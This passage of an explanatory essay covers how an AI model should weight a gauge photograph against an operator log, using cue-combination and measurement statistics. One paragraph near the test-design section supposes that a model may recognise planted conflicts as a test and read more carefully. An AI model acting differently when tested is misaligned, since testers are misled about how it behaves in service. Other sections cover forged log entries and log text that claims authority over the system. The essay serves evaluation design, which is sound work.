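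A designer could imitate the order by giving the log an enormous variance, which would cut its weight to almost nothing. But this would misstate how reliable the log is, so the system would give a poor answer if someone asked whether the log was trustworthy. The approach also fails when the lens fogs up. As the photograph gets less reliable, the formula moves weight to whatever else is available, such as the line's usual pressure. The order still applies when it is harder to follow, so a system that may use only the photograph should report that it can't read the dial.

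The better solution is to apply permissions first and weight what remains. If P is the set of permitted inputs and rᵢ is the reliability of input i, then

wᵢ = rᵢ / (sum of rⱼ over all j in P) for a permitted input, and wᵢ = 0 for any other.

Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether P includes prior knowledge. "Use only the photograph" probably excludes knowledge of the line's usual pressure, so the test needs photographs of abnormal readings. They also have to exclude inputs that contain information from forbidden ones, such as a shift report that quotes the log.

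Minimising error is a reasonable aim only within limits such as those set by permissions and the law. Permissions depend on who gives them, and an instruction typed into the log has no authority to change P. The law can also restrict P, for example by forbidding a lender to consider an applicant's sex even if doing so would improve the predictions.

### Models that read an input badly

The ideal weight depends on the model's own errors, so a model that reads dials badly should give the photograph less weight. If the standard deviation of its dial readings is 8 instead of 2, their variance is 64, and the photograph's ideal weight falls from 0.8 to 16/80 = 0.2. A model that gives the photograph this weight meets its weight band exactly, but its expected squared error is 12.8, four times that of the competent reader.

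Raising the weight would increase this model's squared error, to 41.6 at a weight of 0.8. Because the model reads the needle so poorly, it is right to rely mostly on the log. The specification therefore needs a separate minimum standard for how well the model reads images, such as a standard deviation of at most 2 on clear photographs. Otherwise, a developer could meet the weight band and never improve the model's readings.

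Perception researchers have a measure, efficiency, that could serve as such a standard. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) explains how to calculate it by comparing an observer's sensitivity with that of an ideal observer, where 1 means ideal performance. Jones warns that the ideal depends on the assumptions behind it, so people in one study can outperform the ideal observer in another. For the gauge, a trained person who reads the same photographs is a safer reference, because fog and glare limit that person too.

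Single-input errors can also include noise that has nothing to do with the input. Landy and colleagues discuss decision noise, which enters after an observer has combined the cues. Testing one cue at a time adds this noise to both variances, which makes the predicted weights more equal. Rounding has the same effect when an AI model gives its answers in whole bars. It adds about 8.3 to each variance, raising them from 4 and 16 to 12.3 and 24.3 and lowering the photograph's predicted weight from 0.8 to 0.66. With a tolerance of 0.1, a tester would then fail a model that weighted its inputs perfectly. Landy and colleagues cite two studies of people that found decision noise to be negligible. For a model, the tester can remove most of the rounding noise by asking for another decimal place.

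### Inputs that share their errors

Researchers usually assume that the noise in one cue is unrelated to the noise in the other, although Scheller and Nardini note that this may not always hold. The assumption is fairly natural for sight and hearing, which use different organs, but much less so for pictures and text, because people often write the text after looking at the picture.

According to Landy and colleagues, Oruç, Maloney and Landy worked out in 2003 how an ideal observer handles correlated cues. If the errors are Gaussian, the best estimate is still a weighted average, but the weights take the correlation into account. With standard deviations σ₁ for the photograph and σ₂ for the log, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the log's weight is

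w_log = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

This is the covariance formula from the discussion of weight bands, rewritten for the log. In *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, Nisius (2014) derives the same weight for combining measurements in physics. With standard deviations of 2 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 4 − 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 0, so the log should get no weight.

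This happens when someone copies the log from the same photograph. Suppose the copied entry equals the model's reading of the dial plus unrelated slips. The covariance of the two errors is then σ₁², because they share only the photograph's error. Dividing by σ₁σ₂ gives a correlation of σ₁/σ₂, which is 2/4 here. Such a log repeats the photograph's error and adds the slips, so it provides no new information about the pressure.

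The table shows how the log's ideal weight changes with the correlation, for the same two standard deviations. The last column is for a model that assumes independence and always gives the log a weight of 0.2.

| Correlation | Ideal weight of the log | Standard deviation with the ideal weight | Standard deviation with a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
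| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 1.93 | 2.23 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 1.47 | 2.35 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the model that assumes independence does worse than it would using the photograph alone, which gives 2.00. It is also overconfident, because the independence formula still predicts 1.79.

When the correlation is above 0.5, the ideal weight for the log becomes negative. With the dial at 6.0, the log at 6.4 and a correlation of 0.7, the best estimate is 5.93, which is below both readings. Lyons and Chapon (2017), in *Combining parameter values or p-values*, explain that when errors are strongly correlated, both readings probably lie on the same side of the truth, and the less accurate one is probably further away. The best estimate is then beyond the better reading, on the side away from the worse one. In a simulation by Nisius with a correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of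 0.85 and 1.15, the true value fell between the two estimates only about 14% of the time, compared with half the time for independent errors.

An operator shouldn't demand negative weights, though. Lyons and Chapon warn that the combined result is sensitive to the exact uncertainties and correlation. When two results are highly correlated, they suggest choosing one, based on how accurate each method should be, instead of combining them. Setting the log's weight to zero at a correlation of 0.7 raises the standard deviation only from 1.93 to 2.00.

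Few logs are perfect copies. If the operator and the model look at the same photograph and misread it in different ways, the log adds some information. Suppose the photograph's variance is 4, of which 3 comes from glare that misleads both of them and 1 from the model's own misreading. If the operator's own mistakes add 13, the log's total variance is still 16 and its ideal weight is 1/(1 + 13), or 0.07.

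A tester can estimate the correlation by giving the model each input alone for the same set of pressures and correlating the two sets of errors. With 100 pairs of errors, an estimate of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63, which puts the log's ideal weight between roughly −0.1 and 0.1.

If nobody can measure the correlation, the author has to plan for the worst. Gustafsson and Hendeby, in teaching material from Linköping University, use the term "safe fusion" for combining estimates whose dependence is unknown. For a single number, a cautious answer is easy to work out. If the photograph has a weight w between 0 and 1, the largest possible standard deviation of the combined estimate is

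wσ₁ + (1 − w)σ₂,

which occurs when the errors are perfectly correlated. This is smallest when w = 1. An author who knows nothing about the dependence and wants a guarantee should therefore require the system to use only the better input.

### Evidence from an opponent

The formula assumes that the log's error is accidental, but a forger chooses the error and, if the weight is fixed, can move the answer by any amount. If the log has a weight of 0.2, entering a pressure 5 bar too high raises the answer by 1 bar. The forged entry wouldn't make the system less certain, because the combined variance doesn't depend on how far apart the readings are.

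A forged log can also look precise. An entry such as "6.600 bar, checked twice" may lead a model to give it more weight. Lyons and Chapon show how weighting by apparent precision can fail. A detector counts 100 cosmic rays in one week and 1 in the next, and the usual estimates of uncertainty are 10 and 1. Inverse-variance weighting then gives a combined count of 2 ± 1, which is absurd. The weights should depend on the true accuracies, which are equal because the same detector ran for the same time, so the combined count is 50.5 ± 5. Likewise, the variance of the plant's log should come from its past errors against a calibrated instrument, not from the number of decimals. But a history of honest entries offers little protection against the first forged one.

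Statisticians use robust estimation to limit the influence of values that don't fit the rest. A trimmed mean, for example, leaves out or discounts the most extreme values. Landy and colleagues explain that this is hard to apply to perception because people usually have so few cues that it is often unclear which one is the outlier.

Their alternative allows that the assumption behind a cue may be false. An ellipse in an image is a good cue to slant if the real object is a circle. In their example, 90% of ellipses come from circles and the rest from other shapes. When the ellipse and the view from two eyes suggest similar slants, the ideal observer averages them. When they differ a lot, the object probably isn't a circle, so the observer gives the ellipse very little weight.

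The same calculation works for the log. Assume that 98% of entries are genuine, with a standard deviation of 0.4 bar, and that the other 2% could be anything from 0 to 10 bar. With the dial at 6.0, an entry of 7.0 raises the estimate by 0.19 bar and an entry of 7.3 raises it by 0.22, but an entry of 8.0 raises it by less than 0.01. This limits how far a forger can raise the estimate, but someone who knows the formula can still enter 7.3 every day and keep the estimate too high.

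The sample specification has a similar ceiling, because it forbids a combined reading when the dial and the log differ by more than 1.3 bar. A log entry just inside this limit raises the answer by 0.26 bar. If fog makes the photograph only as reliable as the log, the same entry raises the answer by 0.65 bar, so a forger who can also smear the lens has much more influence.

These calculations protect the dial because they assume that only the log can be false, but someone could also swap the photograph. Landy and colleagues report experiments by Girshick and Banks in which two visual cues to slant conflicted strongly, and sometimes one prevailed and sometimes the other. A model in which either cue could be badly wrong predicted these results well. An operator can't use that model of human behavior to work out which input a forger has changed. That is a security question, and it depends on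 who can edit the log and who has access to the camera.

A third source helps more than a better formula. If a second sensor and the dial show 6.0 and 6.1, the median of the three readings lies between those values whatever the forger enters in the log. With only two sources, the system can report the conflict but can't resolve it. The source condition protects against mix-ups but doesn't stop fraud, since a forger can copy the right tag number and time.

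### Test inputs and ordinary inputs

Planted conflicts are useful only if the model treats them like the disagreements it encounters in use, and it may not if they are too large. Landy and colleagues suggest checking whether the results stay the same across conflict sizes. For the gauge, a tester could plant conflicts of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 bar and find the size at which the model starts to give the log less weight. The weight band would apply below that size and the source condition above it.

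A test can be unnatural in ways other than size. In a 1993 experiment that Landy and colleagues discuss, Buckley and Frisby varied the depth of a ridge as shown by its surface texture and by the difference between the two eyes' views. When people looked at real ridges made of card, the perceived depth followed the difference between the eyes almost completely, with a slope of about 0.95. The slope was lower on a computer screen, probably because the eyes' focus showed that the screen was flat, a cue the experimenters hadn't included in their design. A later study supported this explanation. When people viewed the real ridges through pinholes, which remove most of the information from focus, the results resembled those for the screen.

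A gauge test can also contain unplanned cues. A tester might change the log entry to 6.7 but leave a running average elsewhere on the sheet that fits only 6.2. If the model then follows the dial, the log seems to have less weight than it does in service. Computer-drawn dials, or a typed entry on an otherwise handwritten sheet, could mislead a tester in the same way.

A model might also take the conflict as a sign that someone is testing it. If it then reads the dial with special care, the test measures a weight that the model doesn't normally use. This could happen even if the model isn't hiding anything, since training on many examples with planted errors could produce the same habit.

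The tester can avoid this problem by using real logging errors. The photograph and the log rise and fall together in the plant's records, but the tester can subtract the true pressure, measured by a calibrated instrument, from both the log entry and the model's answer. If the answers are on average 0.08 bar too high when the log is 0.4 bar too high, the log's weight is 0.2. There are no planted errors for the model to recognise. The method assumes that the photograph's errors are unrelated to the log's, because shared errors would make the log look more influential than it is.

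Testing with real errors also takes more readings than planting conflicts. To estimate the log's weight to within 0.1 for a model that blends with the ideal weights, a tester needs about 60 readings, compared with 40 planted conflicts of 0.5 bar. For a model that copies the log 60% of the time, the tester needs about 315 readings, compared with about 117 planted conflicts. A sensible plan is to use planted conflicts for most of the testing and real errors as a check. If the log's estimated weight is 0.2 with planted conflicts and 0.6 with real errors, the planted conflicts were not representative.

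### From pressures to meanings

A system can't average answers such as "overcast" and "clear" the way it can average readings of 6.0 and 6.4 bar. The log-odds rule avoids this problem by adding up the evidence for each possible answer. It predicted the preferences of small open models well, but Barua and colleagues say they fitted its weights to behaviour rather than deriving them from a theory of how models should behave. Their experiment treated neither answer as correct, so it couldn't show which weights would have been best.

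Barua and colleagues call an observer calibrated if each input shifts the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone, which makes both weights 1. This only requires the model to be consistent with itself. For example, a model given a text alone might be 98% sure of its answer but right only 80% of the time. Its log-odds are then 3.9, while its accuracy justifies only 1.4. The text should therefore have a weight of about 1.4/3.9, or 0.36, and a weight of 1 would make the answer follow the text far too often. A specification for meanings therefore needs questions with known answers, so that a tester can compare confidence with accuracy for each input.

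Copied evidence is a problem here too. If a picture and a caption are independent and each makes an answer 80% likely, starting from even odds, adding their log-odds gives 94%. If the caption writer only repeated what was visible in the picture, the right figure is still 80%. Barua and colleagues assume that a model treats its inputs as independent, but whether they are independent depends on how people produced them. A model that always adds the log-odds will be overconfident when a caption only repeats its picture.

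Calculating the ideal answer requires knowing how often each cue occurs with each meaning, which experimenters can arrange in a laboratory. *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories* used two invented categories, "taygoo" and "dohkah", defined by the pitch of a tone and the number of dots on a display. The researchers controlled every example that people learned from, so they knew how strongly each pitch and number of dots supported each category. Nobody has comparable figures for every way a photograph can look overcast.

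In some apparent conflicts about meaning, both sources can be right. For example, a passage may describe the sky in the morning while the photograph shows it in the afternoon. Before weighing the two, a system has to work out what each one describes, which is much harder than comparing tag numbers. The correct answer may also be neither of the two that the tester scores. The log-odds rule therefore suits questions with a fixed list of answers and a known correct one, such as whether a valve is open or closed. For open-ended questions, an author will usually have to settle for a permission list or a direction rule.

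### What human performance adds

None of these premises is about people. The inverse-variance rule follows from the arithmetic of random errors, and would hold even if no one in an experiment had ever followed it. Physicists use it to combine measurements without considering human perception. People often come close to the rule and lean towards vision, but neither finding shows whether the rule is right for a gauge reader.

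The rule can serve as a description of how an observer combines cues or as a standard for how a system ought to combine them. Scarfe calls it the most popular of several theories of how people combine cues. Researchers revise a description that doesn't match behaviour, whereas an operator rejects a system that doesn't meet the standard or has it repaired. A log-odds rule that gives text a weight of 1 and images a weight of 0.2 might predict a model's answers perfectly, and the model could still be unfit to read gauges.

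Landy and colleagues defend optimality as a starting point for studying people. They argue that natural selection and learning have probably made perception efficient at tasks that matter for survival, at least with natural stimuli. They add that if people seem to do badly, researchers may have misunderstood the task. They also report that people plan movements with rewards and penalties almost optimally, but that many use poor strategies in comparable visual tasks, which seem less likely to matter for survival.

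This defence doesn't apply to AI models. Training adjusts a model to its training data, in which the log may nearly always be right. The robot policies that ignored their instructions had learned a strategy that was efficient in scenes where the layout already identified the task. A model can be well adapted to its training and still do badly in the plant, so an operator has no reason to assume that a departure from the ideal weight serves a useful purpose there.

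The specification itself may be mistaken, though. If the log is a copy of the photograph and the specification's author doesn't know it, a model that gives the log no weight is right, and a weight band of 0.1 to 0.3 for the log is wrong. Measuring error against the calibrated instrument can settle such cases. If a model is consistently more accurate than the specification's ideal observer, the author should look for a false assumption, such as independence, before failing the model.

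Experiments show that people can meet this kind of standard under realistic conditions. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, researchers added noise to one visual cue to depth, the difference between the two eyes' views. People immediately gave that cue less weight, whether the other cue was an object's familiar size (60 people) or a sound they had only recently learned to use (55 people). An operator who requires a model to rely less on a photograph as soon as the lens fogs up is therefore asking for a kind of adjustment that people have already made.

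Human results can also suggest how much tolerance to allow. People lose little precision by favouring vision, and it would be odd to fail a gauge reader for an equally small loss. But the acceptable loss depends on what happens in the plant when a reading is wrong, which the operator has to judge without help from perception research.
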